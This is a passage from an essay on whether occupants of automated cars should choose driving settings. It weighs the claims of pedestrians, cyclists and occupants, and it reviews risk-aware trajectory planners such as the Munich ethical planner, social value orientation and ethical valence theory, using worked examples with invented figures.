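Choosing a profile also doesn't give an owner much control over a particular crash. She may have no idea how fast a car set to "hurried" will pass a parked van. Soltanzadeh and colleagues accept the principle that we are responsible for things only to the extent that we control them, which makes it hard to blame her for more than a careless choice. If the car learned from her habits, she may not have chosen a profile at all. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, have related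 doubts about holding users liable for failing to watch the road and intervene. They suggest that wrongly blaming someone for another person's death would be a form of defamation.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends leaving some responsibility gaps open. A pedestrian's family might well disagree after a fatal crash, but the law could compensate them without finding anyone to blame. Holding the owner responsible helps the pedestrian herself only if it makes the owner more careful beforehand.

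Soltanzadeh and colleagues also concede that regulators could ban settings that discriminate by race or gender, because minor restrictions are acceptable when they protect others from severe harm. They compare such restrictions to compulsory seat belts, which is an odd comparison because a belt mostly protects its wearer. But the principle is sound, and it extends further than they take it, since it would also rule out a setting that endangers a pedestrian to save the occupant three seconds.

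### Lin's objection to the dial

Lin (2014) expected that an adjustable dial would not even protect manufacturers from blame. To show why, he imagined offensive settings, such as saving rich people over poor people or Christians over Muslims. Someone hit by such a car could sue the manufacturer for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting the customer run it, since it was predictable that someone like her would be the victim.

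Any responsibility that did shift to the customer could be heavy. A customer who chose a setting months earlier lacks the excuse of a driver who swerves in panic and hits a child. Lin compares the difference to that between murder and manslaughter, because the customer foresaw who would be hit and meant it to happen. Public demand for these settings doesn't change his mind. He cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide, but 64% would have let a child die to save themselves.

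One reply is that regulators could remove the offensive options and leave only a choice about how much weight to give the owner's life. Lin anticipates this, and says many people would also be offended by someone who assumed that his life mattered more than the lives of 10 or 100 strangers. A middle setting that counts the owner slightly more than a stranger is harder to condemn, and Lin's examples don't show that it would be wrong.

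The comparison with murder is also too strong. Hölzer explains the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. An owner who sets her car to protect herself doesn't need the pedestrian to die, and would presumably be relieved if the pedestrian jumped clear. Contissa and colleagues found that a plea of necessity might even excuse her legally. But foreseen harm still needs a justification, and saving a little time is a weak one. Choosing a hurried profile for city streets is therefore closer to careless or reckless driving than to murder.

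Lin's objection applies to every setting, because a fixed rule also has predictable victims. His argument therefore can't show by itself that a mandatory setting is better than a personal one, but it does show that a manufacturer can't justify a setting to its victims by saying that a customer wanted it. Lin admits that a manufacturer can be blamed whether its car swerves or not. He suggests that the law could limit manufacturers' liability, as it does for vaccine makers, or that regulators could set standards if the industry doesn't.

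### What people outside the car can claim

Denying occupants a right to choose how the car drives doesn't settle what third parties may demand. Their claims are easiest to defend for a pedestrian using a crossing lawfully, and harder to defend for one who steps out from behind a parked van where crossing is illegal.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that requiring everyone's consent to every risk would bring traffic to a halt, because people constantly expose each other to small risks. He would instead allow someone to impose a risk only as part of a fair social practice that also benefits the person at risk.

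Selfish automated cars could make third parties safer than human drivers did and still be hard to call fair. In the invented figures, selfish cars raised the yearly risk to a person who never travels by car from 10 to 18 in a million. If human drivers had exposed her to a risk of 30 in a million, she would be safer than before, but she would still bear the extra 8 in a million for a much smaller benefit to each occupant.

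It seems too harsh to say that a pedestrian who crosses unlawfully has left the practice and lost its protection, because nearly everyone makes mistakes on the road, and occupants get out and walk too. People designing a fair practice would want some protection for their own lapses, but they would also want the rules about crossing to matter. Hansson's principle can therefore support slowing near the van and braking hard for the pedestrian, but it gives her a weak claim to have the car swerve into a person waiting on the pavement.

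Another claim is that people who gain from a risk should bear more of it. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Lin suggests that whoever introduces a risk to society, such as a new kind of robot car, might have to bear most of it. He adds that it wouldn't be unreasonable to put a cyclist's safety above a driver's.

The pedestrian who steps out also benefits, because she avoids walking to the next crossing, but unlike the occupant, she mostly endangers herself. She can reasonably be expected to bear the risk that remains when a car passes at a careful speed, but the occupant should not add to it by hurrying. The principle becomes harder to apply as automated cars become common and seem less of a new risk, or if they replace worse drivers, since they may then reduce the risk to cyclists overall. It can also be hard to identify who benefits, as when a car is delivering the pedestrian's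 own shopping.

The claim from vulnerability depends least on who is at fault. As quoted by Romanova (2024) in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an expert group advising the European Commission, says that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, who should not be expected to adapt to new dangers. It also calls for distributing risk to improve both road safety and equality between categories of road users.

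A child chasing a ball and an adult crossing unlawfully have equally little to protect them, so both have a claim to care based on their vulnerability. Human drivers already recognise this claim to some extent. Goodall observes that a driver who takes a slight risk to avoid a jaywalker is protecting someone to whom she owes no legal duty. But vulnerability can't establish how much care is enough. Taken alone, it might require cars to travel at walking pace beside every row of parked cars. It also offers little help when a car must choose between endangering a pedestrian and endangering a motorcyclist.

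Some people would probably step out more often if they knew that cars always stopped. That is a reason to keep crossing rules and perhaps to fine people who break them, but not a good reason to let occupants choose how much danger those people face. This is especially so because the car can't know whether the next person to step out from behind a van will be a reckless adult or a child.

### Can a car have no ethics settings?

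Bracanović would avoid the choice by building cars without ethics settings, by which he means rules for choosing one life over another. A mandatory setting would save more people, but he argues that how they are saved also matters. Many societies refuse to torture kidnappers or pay ransoms, even when doing so might save lives. Many people also oppose autonomous weapons because the weapons might kill civilians unintentionally, so he thinks it unrealistic to expect the public to accept cars that would choose innocent victims on purpose.

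He also worries that later versions of a compulsory rule could use people's age, health, profession and criminal record, and that the public might never learn how the software weighed these factors. That is a good reason to forbid the use of such data, though a rule that counted all lives equally wouldn't need it.

A car's approach speed affects who lives, though he could reply that it isn't an ethics setting, because his definition covers rules that select a victim. Suppose the software takes half a second to react and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out just far enough ahead for a car doing 40 km/h to stop, a car doing 50 km/h hits her at about 34 km/h. Covering 100 metres at 40 km/h takes 1.8 seconds longer than at 50 km/h.

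Engineers can't avoid this trade-off by leaving the speed out of the code, because a car that copies human drivers still passes the van at some speed. Keeping lane and speed constant is also a choice, as is stopping. Rafiee, Wu and Sattar (2023), in *Philosophical and Legal Approach to Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose randomised decisions for certain dilemmas. This would at least avoid favouring a particular person, but nobody would want a car to choose randomly between driving at 40 km/h and 50 km/h.

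The distance a car keeps from other road users raises the same problem. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic. Goodall describes a car that follows at a longer distance when the vehicle ahead would do more damage than usual in a crash. Heavier vehicles tend to do more damage, so such a car could eventually have disproportionately more crashes with small, cheap vehicles. If the owners of those vehicles mostly had low incomes, many people would see this as discrimination, although the engineers only wanted to improve safety.

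Bracanović's argument is a better reason to limit occupants' settings than to eliminate them. Software can follow a rule about speed near parked vans without ranking the people who might be behind them. His test of presumed consent could also help to choose that speed. Most pedestrians want deliveries, buses and ambulances to reach them, so they can be presumed to accept some risk from traffic, but not an extra risk that only lets someone arrive a few seconds earlier.

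### The occupant's claim not to be sacrificed

Occupants can accept all of this and still object to a car that might kill them. In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, said that the company's future Level 4 cars would save the people inside. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) reported his reasoning that a car should save the people it knows it can save, because if it sacrificed its occupants, nobody could be sure what would happen next to the people it had tried to save. He added that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. The company soon distanced itself from the remark and denied that it had decided in favour of occupants.

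Uncertainty doesn't justify always putting occupants first. Suppose staying on course leaves the occupant unhurt but has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving has a 30% chance of killing the occupant and still has a 20% chance of killing the pedestrian. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for staying on course and 0.5 for swerving. Von Hugo's reasoning would lead to the worse option, staying on course, because the occupant is then certain to survive.

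The occupant might do better to appeal to Philippa Foot's view, described by Hölzer, that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. Driving her into a wall would harm her, but the car is already heading for the pedestrian, so hitting him would also be harm rather than a failure to help. The distinction therefore doesn't favour her when he is crossing lawfully. If he stepped out unlawfully, she can add that he created the emergency and that she shouldn't have to die for his mistake.

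Lin takes a middle position in Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*. He wouldn't want his own car to sacrifice him to save one or two others, but he thinks it plainly wrong for a car to protect its occupant no matter how many people it kills. This leaves open how many other lives would outweigh the occupant's. Still, it seems reasonable that nobody should have to ride in a car programmed to kill them to save one stranger who stepped in front of it.

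An occupant's claim not to be sacrificed is much smaller than a right to drive however she likes. Hölzer argues that cars should normally respond to an imminent crash by braking, not by swerving. Braking usually jolts an occupant who is wearing a seat belt, but it keeps her from hitting the wall. Her claim doesn't entitle her to pass the van faster beforehand, when slowing down would delay her by a few seconds and might prevent the emergency.

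### Choices that can stay personal

Occupants can keep control of many choices, such as the destination, cabin temperature, music and gentle acceleration, because these barely affect anyone outside the car. However, a comfort setting shouldn't soften the braking when someone is in the way. Occupants can also reasonably ask for more caution than the law requires, provided the car doesn't become a hazard by driving too slowly on a fast road.

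Occupants should also be free to choose some considerate settings. Soltanzadeh and colleagues mention one that slows the car to let another vehicle join a busy road and another that stops it for an animal. Both can be good choices if the car behind has room to react. A person travelling alone might also choose a setting that puts her at more risk to protect a stranger, which is the strongest part of Millar's argument.

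Miller's proposal covers speed and overtaking, which are only partly personal choices. An occupant has a claim to decide whether to pass a slow lorry on an empty motorway, but no comparable claim to exceed the speed limit or pass close to a cyclist. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, favours this kind of compromise, with mandated defaults and limited user control. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, would divide the ethical decisions among national rules, manufacturers' policies and buyers' attitudes.

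The choice of route is usually personal too. Soltanzadeh and colleagues describe an owner who normally minimises emissions but picks the quickest route on a day when she is in a hurry. Others may prefer a scenic route. But if thousands of cars take the same short cut past a primary school, residents have good reason to ask the city to close that road to through traffic. Occupants can choose for any reason among the roads the city leaves open, as long as the car drives carefully.

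## How can a car's planner count risk to people outside?

Weighting third parties' risk in the cost function helps a cyclist only if the planner can estimate how much danger each manoeuvre poses to her. Several research groups have built planners that do this and tested them mostly in simulation.

### From a trajectory to a risk for each person

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich describe such a planner in their 2023 journal article *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Several later studies build on the article or criticise it.

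The planner first generates many trajectories from the car's current position and speed. A neural network then predicts where each detected road user will go. Each prediction is a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner calculates the probability of a collision at each moment by comparing this spread with the car's planned position.

Next, it estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). This depends mainly on how much the collision changes that person's speed. If road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is:

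Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into a cyclist riding the same way at 20 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The harm *H* is then:

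*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub>))

Geisslinger and colleagues took the coefficients from US crash records and measured harm as the probability of a serious injury. They fitted one version of the model for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The model leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

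A person's risk at any moment is the collision probability multiplied by *H*, and the planner keeps the highest value along the trajectory. Driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds can therefore score no worse than passing her in two, as long as the most dangerous moment is equally dangerous in both cases. The planner scores the trajectories, chooses one, and starts again at the next time step.

### Passing a cyclist

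Suppose a car with one occupant comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. It can pass close to her, move over towards the opposite lane, or wait 8 seconds for a safer place to overtake. In invented units, the risks are:

| Manoeuvre | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 9 | None |
| Moving over | 4 | 4 | None |
| Waiting | 1 | 1 | 8 seconds |

If the planner counts only the occupant's risk and delay, the close pass totals 1, moving over totals 4, and waiting totals 1 plus the value of 8 seconds. The car chooses the lowest total, so it passes close however little the occupant's time is worth, because waiting doesn't make him any safer.

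If the planner counts both people's risk, the total penalty is 10 for the close pass, 8 for moving over, and 2 + 8*c* for waiting, where *c* is the penalty for one second of delay. The car never passes close, because moving over has a lower penalty. It waits if *c* is less than 0.75 units and moves over if *c* is more.

Now suppose a calm driving profile values each second saved at 0.4 units and a hurried one values it at 1.2. The calm car waits. The hurried car moves over, which saves the occupant 8 seconds but raises each person's risk from 1 to 4, with no benefit to the cyclist. Both profiles give her safety the same weight, yet the occupant's choice between them changes her risk.

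The same setting does more harm if the planner counts her risk at half its value. The cost is then 5.5 for the close pass, 6 for moving over, and 1.5 + 8*c* for waiting. The calm car still waits, but the hurried one passes close, which raises her risk from 1 to 9.

Counting more people doesn't always help the cyclist either. If moving over also imposes 3 units of risk on an oncoming driver, its total penalty rises to 11. A hurried car that counts everyone equally would then pass close, which has a penalty of 10. The planner should count the oncoming driver's risk, but a planner that only adds up risk can still leave most of it with the cyclist.

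### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues try to prevent this by combining five principles. One, the maximum acceptable risk, applies before any scoring. The planner sorts trajectories into four groups: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding the risk limit, and valid. It turns to a worse group only when the better ones are empty. In the researchers' example, overtaking two cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind them.

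In the invented example, a limit of 5 on any one person's risk would rule out the close pass, and a limit of 3 would leave waiting as the only option, whichever profile the occupant picked. A limit can therefore protect the cyclist from a hurried setting in a way that a weight can't. If no trajectory is valid, the planner scores them on risk alone, ignoring travel time and comfort.

Among valid trajectories, the cost is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which covers progress towards the destination. The other four principles make up the risk cost:

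*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

- *J*<sub>B</sub> stands for total risk. It is the sum of everyone's risk divided by the number of detected road users.
- *J*<sub>E</sub> stands for equality. It is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- *J*<sub>M</sub> stands for the worst-off. It is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Harm is at most 1, so a higher γ makes this term smaller.
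- *J*<sub>R</sub> stands for responsibility. It adds up a share *r* of the risk of each person who helped to create the danger, and the planner subtracts it.

For the cyclist and the occupant, *J*<sub>B</sub> is 5 for the close pass, 4 for moving over and 1 for waiting. The equality term, *J*<sub>E</sub>, is 8 for the close pass and 0 for the other two. It therefore counts heavily against the close pass, but it would be a poor guide on its own, because it is the same for waiting, where both people face a risk of 1, as for moving over, where both face a risk of 4.

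The responsibility term matters most to a pedestrian who steps into the road unlawfully. For each road user, the planner calculates the area that person could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a pedestrian's area, the planner can treat her as responsible and discount her risk. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping out when they know the car will stop. They never set *r* to 1, because the car would then leave her risk out of the total.

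The planner also assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however well they behave, because their mass and speed create most of the danger. If one car runs into the back of another, the planner assigns responsibility for that crash to the car behind.

The discount is crude. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is running for her life, and that the software can't be expected to distinguish the two. The discount also doesn't vary with age, so a child chasing a ball would presumably get the same discount as an adult.

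Another problem with the formula is that, as printed, it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction. With ten road users, a pedestrian's risk has a weight of one tenth in the total, but a responsibility share of 0.2 would subtract twice that, so this part of the score would improve as the pedestrian's risk rose. The researchers explicitly want to avoid rewarding the car for endangering people. Dividing both terms by the same number would fix the problem.

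### How the Munich planner performed

The 2,000 test scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The researchers gave every principle the same weight. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

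The ethical planner protected vulnerable road users better than the selfish planner did, and the highest risks to the car's occupants were similar with both. A third planner, which ignored risk, was the most dangerous for everybody. Protecting the occupants therefore also protected other people to some extent, presumably because a crash with another car endangers the people in both.

The simulated crashes support the ethical planner less clearly than the risk estimates do. Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from all the crashes and found that people outside the car suffered about as much with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. They attribute this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. Both explanations are plausible, but the clearest evidence for the planner is still that it lowers estimated risk, which is measured by a model that the planner's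 own developers designed.

### When the principles disagree

According to a later summary by engineers in the Netherlands and Germany, Kirchmair and Paulo object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that the Munich planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly conflict in certain situations.

Suppose one trajectory gives the occupant a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives each of them a risk of 4. The total-risk principle favours the first trajectory, because its total is 6 rather than 8, and the equality principle favours the second. Choosing the second lowers the cyclist's risk by 1 but raises the occupant's by 3.

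Under the worst-off principle, a close pass can even rank better than a wide one. Suppose passing slowly with little room has a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2, while passing faster with plenty of room has a 0.1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6. The slow pass carries more than three times as much risk (0.002 against 0.0006). But *J*<sub>M</sub> doesn't include probability, so the slow pass, with its lower harm, ranks better.

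Another way to put the worst-off first does take probability into account. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes a method by Leben that compares each person's probability of survival. The method selects the manoeuvre that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance, and chooses at random if manoeuvres remain tied. In the cyclist example, it would rule out the close pass because of her risk of 9.

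People also weigh total harm against fairness, so disagreement between principles isn't a decisive objection. But a planner that follows five reasonable principles can drive in very different ways, depending on how much weight it gives each one.

### Orientation, courtesy and valence

A simpler approach is to give the car a single number for how much it cares about others. Social value orientation expresses this as an angle φ:

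total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward

When the angle φ is 0°, the car considers only its occupant. At 45° it counts both sides equally, and at 90° it considers only other people. If the planner treats risk and delay as negative rewards, it weights the cyclist's risk at tan φ times the occupant's. At 45°, the car waits for the cyclist if it counts a second of delay as less than 0.75 units, as before. At about 63°, where her risk counts double, that threshold rises to 1.125 units. Below about 31°, her risk counts for less than 0.6 of the occupant's, and the close pass scores better than moving over, so a hurried car passes close.

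It is hard to decide what "others' reward" should include. If three cars are queuing behind and their occupants' time counts as much as the first occupant's, the penalty for waiting is 2 + 32*c*, and the car waits only if the penalty per second is less than about 0.19 units. A car with a considerate angle could therefore squeeze past the cyclist for the benefit of other drivers. If engineers infer the angle from the way the owner drives, it also reflects whatever the owner neglects.

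A courtesy term penalises the car according to how much worse off it makes someone compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the car had not been there or had kept out of the way. This can capture effects that a collision estimate misses, like forcing a driver to brake or making a pedestrian step back onto the kerb.

If a planner counts only the extra risk to people outside the car, how well it protects them depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a cyclist's risk while the car waits behind her, which is 1. The extra risk is then 8 for a close pass, 3 for moving over and 0 for waiting. Adding this to the occupant's cost produces the same choices as counting her full risk. But if engineers set the baseline at 4, her risk in an ordinary overtake, and count only the risk above it, the planner leaves out the benefit of making her safer than usual by waiting. The car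 then waits only if a second of delay counts for less than 0.375 units, half the previous threshold.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, base ethical valence theory on the idea that every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. A person's claim to safety grows with how badly they are likely to be hurt. A valence is a weight that adjusts the claim according to what society finds acceptable, for instance by favouring more vulnerable road users. A moral profile is a rule for resolving conflicts between claims. One profile favours the person with the highest valence in a collision unless the danger to the passenger is severe.

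The weights also affect ordinary driving. An earlier version of the planner penalised the car equally for converging on the predicted path of any other road user, whether a truck or a pedestrian. The new version multiplies that penalty by a weight based on the valences of the other person and the car's passengers. When the other person's claim is stronger, the penalty is larger and the car is more likely to slow down or keep its distance. A weight of 2 on the cyclist would have the same effect as an angle of about 63°.

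Evans and colleagues propose that if a collision is unavoidable, the car should obey the traffic code and stay off the pavement, so that it doesn't endanger people who had no part in the conflict. Within those limits, it would minimise the largest expected harm, provided nobody else's harm passes a set threshold. This would protect the bystander in Lawlor's example of seven people at the side of a road.

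Valences are also the most worrying part of the theory. The Munich planner deliberately excludes age and gender, but Evans and colleagues list both among the possible criteria. They say a valence should reflect things like vulnerability, fairness and liability, not a person's popularity. But they also want passengers' expectations to count, including the expectation of special treatment for owning or renting the car, so a valence can strengthen the occupant's claim as easily as the cyclist's.

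Their own example, an imagined coffee machine that serves young men but never old women, shows the risk. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but people would still see its behaviour as discrimination. A car with the wrong valences could discriminate in the same way through its braking distances. Limiting the criteria to physical vulnerability and conduct on the road would keep most of what is useful in the theory.

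### Risk from the other person's side

All of these methods use the car's own estimates, but other people may know much less about what the car will do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The car's sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, even though it surprises the people in the other vehicle.

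Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences in what each side knows and in how badly a crash would hurt each side. They are right about knowledge, but their point about severity seems too strong, because in the Munich harm model a collision changes a cyclist's speed far more than the car's.

One planner can calculate risk in three ways. The egoistic risk cost is the average risk to the car from each of the other road users. The altruistic cost is the average risk the car poses to them, accounting for how unsure they are of its next move. The collective cost is the mean of the two. In each mode, the planner balances the chosen cost against keeping the car on its intended path at its intended speed.

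The researchers ran 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging traffic, and 65 recorded on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass.

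This consideration had very little effect on the occupants' progress. On average, the collective car travelled between 1.2% less and 1.7% more distance than the egoistic one, depending on the scenario type and how uncertain the others were. When others could predict its path well, it sometimes drove more assertively. In a merging scenario, for example, it accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed and took a larger gap behind them if it was moderate or high.

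The purely altruistic mode, which ignores the occupants, did worst overall in these scenarios. It put the car at much greater risk but didn't consistently make other road users much safer than the collective mode did. At the T-junction, it also cut the distance travelled by up to 11%.

The percentages describe estimated risk rather than crashes, and there are reasons for caution about the gains. The researchers set other road users' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high for everyone in a scene, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also didn't react to the car, so the simulations can't show whether a less surprised driver brakes or swerves less.

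The scenarios also seem to involve only vehicles, although the paper uses a cyclist to explain the idea. The method could be especially useful for people on foot. A pedestrian who is looking the other way is unlikely to know that a car is coming, so a planner that modeled her viewpoint would have a reason to slow down even if the car's sensors tracked her perfectly.

### Training a car to stay within a risk limit

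Engineers can also build third parties' risk into the training of a car that learns by trial and error. Li and Okhrin combined the Munich harm model and three of its principles (total risk, equality and the worst-off) into one risk cost. During training, the car earns rewards for speed, progress and smoothness but has to keep its expected total risk cost below a limit η. The software does this by maximising:

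expected reward − λ × (expected risk cost − η)

The multiplier λ rises when the car exceeds the risk limit and falls when the car is within it. Unlike a fixed weight, λ keeps rising until going faster is no longer worth the penalty. But the limit applies to the total risk over many moments, so it doesn't rule out one dangerous pass in an otherwise gentle drive. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is stricter in this respect.

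The researchers trained the car on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios from six US cities and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose risk cost covered only the danger to the car, and a standard version with no risk cost at all. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
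| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical car posed the least risk to others. But the selfish car achieved about nine tenths of the same improvement over the standard car, and the difference between the two was small compared with the variation in the results. The figures don't separate pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles. A selfish car gives less weight to avoiding a pedestrian than to avoiding a truck, so the ethical car's advantage might be larger for pedestrians than it is on average.

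Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others makes the car's own occupants safer too. This was true for the two stricter limits, but with the loosest one, the ethical car's own risk was higher than the selfish car's (0.031 versus 0.025).

The training method mattered as much as the cost function. Without the memory network that lets it use past observations, the car posed more risk to others after ethical training (0.213) than after selfish training (0.158). Adding an ethical term to the cost function doesn't guarantee that the car will learn to follow it, so its driving still needs testing.

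In one test scenario, which resembles the cyclist example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The standard car and two of the other versions tried to overtake with very little room. The full ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, even though its risk cost gives cyclists no extra weight. The researchers chose this scenario to illustrate the differences between versions, so it doesn't show how often the car would wait.

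### People the car doesn't know about

Like the controller from Mo and colleagues, the Munich planner leaves out a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because it considers only the road users it has detected. Li and Okhrin assume that the car's sensors work reliably. Their software receives data on at most four pedestrians and cyclists at a time, which could be too few at a busy crossing. To estimate collision risks, it also used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took in the recordings, with some random error added, and a car on the road doesn't have that information.

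Engineers could add a possible pedestrian to the list wherever someone might be hidden. Suppose a car that kept its speed past the van would impose 600 units of risk on a pedestrian who was there, and that slowing would cut this to 40 but take 3 seconds. If somebody is there one time in 200, slowing removes an average of 2.8 units, so it is worthwhile if a second of delay counts as less than about 0.93 units. If somebody is there one time in 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.19. The calm profile, which counts a second as 0.4 units, would slow the car in the first case but not in the second.

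Designers could estimate how often people stand behind vans by using pedestrian counts or data the car's fleet has collected on similar streets. A cautious designer might assume a higher figure near a school.

Detecting more people can also weaken the protection of those at risk. The Munich planner divides total risk by the number of road users, which keeps the term on the same scale in quiet and busy streets, but it doesn't scale down the penalty for delay to match. When only the occupant and the cyclist are counted, the total-risk term makes the car wait if the penalty for a second's delay is below 0.375 on this averaged scale. Adding ten people who are in no danger lowers that threshold to about 0.06, a sixth of what it was, even though the cyclist is in just as much danger. A limit on each person's risk doesn't have this flaw.

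### Errors in the harm estimate

The harm models are deliberately rough because the planner has to evaluate many trajectories very quickly. Leaving out age keeps the car from ranking people, but it also prevents the model from reflecting how much more easily an elderly pedestrian may be injured. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for errors in detecting them or in controlling the car. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the planner and improves its predictions, which should help with the uncertainty about people's paths but not with detection or control errors.

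An error in the harm estimate can have the same effect as an unfair weight. If the model underestimates the cyclist's injuries by half, the planner uses risks of 4.5, 2 and 0.5 for her. Its calculation then gives the same results as one that uses the true risks at half weight, and the hurried car passes close in both cases. Independent crash data would be a better check on the harm estimate than the planner's own risk scores, which would look reassuring even if the estimate were too low.

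### Weights that somebody has to choose

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their test, but they don't recommend particular values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.001 and a harm of 0.5. The risk is then 0.0005, while the worst-off term, which ignores probability, is 0.5 when the exponent γ is 1, a thousand times as large. Setting γ to 10 reduces the worst-off term to about 0.001. How this car treats cyclists therefore depends on γ as well as on the weights.

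People still have to make the ethical choices when a planner learns from data. Evans and colleagues suggest estimating the ordinary driving parameters from recorded traffic, but only after people have defined the valences and engineers have fitted the ethical weights to selected dilemmas. Fitting the ordinary parameters within those constraints is meant to keep them from cancelling the ethical weights. That order is sensible because a large enough weight on progress could override almost any consideration for the cyclist.

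Millan-Blanquel and colleagues propose letting the car's user choose one of six ethical theories, including altruism and egoism. Each theory ranks eight ethical concerns about harm to oneself and to others, and legal requirements limit what the car may do. The choice takes effect only when the car has no safe manoeuvre left, so it would not affect how the car overtakes a cyclist on an ordinary day, whereas a driving profile labelled "hurried" could.

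Geisslinger and colleagues accept that cultures and even individuals may want different settings, and say that user choice is important. But they also write that the weights should come from a consensus among all road users, which would have to include people who never ride in the car. Both aims can be met only if occupants choose within limits that those people helped set.

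## What kinds of default can be set from outside the car?

An externally specified default is a starting behaviour set by someone other than the occupant, such as a legislature, a city that posts a speed limit, or a ratings body that gives cars points for safety. Whether the occupant is free to change the default matters a great deal to people outside the car.

Suppose a city street with a 50 km/h speed limit runs past a primary school for 200 metres, and parked cars hide the kerb. Passing the school takes about 14 seconds at 50 km/h, 18 seconds at 40 km/h and 24 seconds at 30 km/h. A child steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car again reacts in half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second. If the car was travelling at 30 km/h, it stops just short of her. If it was travelling at 40 km/h, it is still moving at about 28 km/h when it hits her, and if it was travelling at 50 km/h,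 it is still moving at about 44 km/h.

### Five designs on one street

Left to themselves, a very cautious owner would pass the school at 15 km/h, a careful one at 30 km/h and a hurried one at 50 km/h. Five kinds of default would change those speeds (in km/h) as follows:

| Design | Very cautious owner | Careful owner | Hurried owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Fixed setting of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
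| Floor of protection: no faster than 40 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Bounded range: 25 to 40 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Changeable default of 30 that returns at each start | 15 or 30 | 30 | 30 or 50 |
| Default by place: no faster than 30 at school times | 15 | 30 | 30, or 50 at night |

The fixed setting at least partly protects the child from the hurried owner, but it also makes the careful owner's car hit a child it would otherwise have missed. Occupants have no say over speed. They could evade the rule only by altering the software or by driving the car themselves, which gets around all five designs. Compliance is easy to check because a roadside camera can detect any car that drives down an empty street at a different speed.

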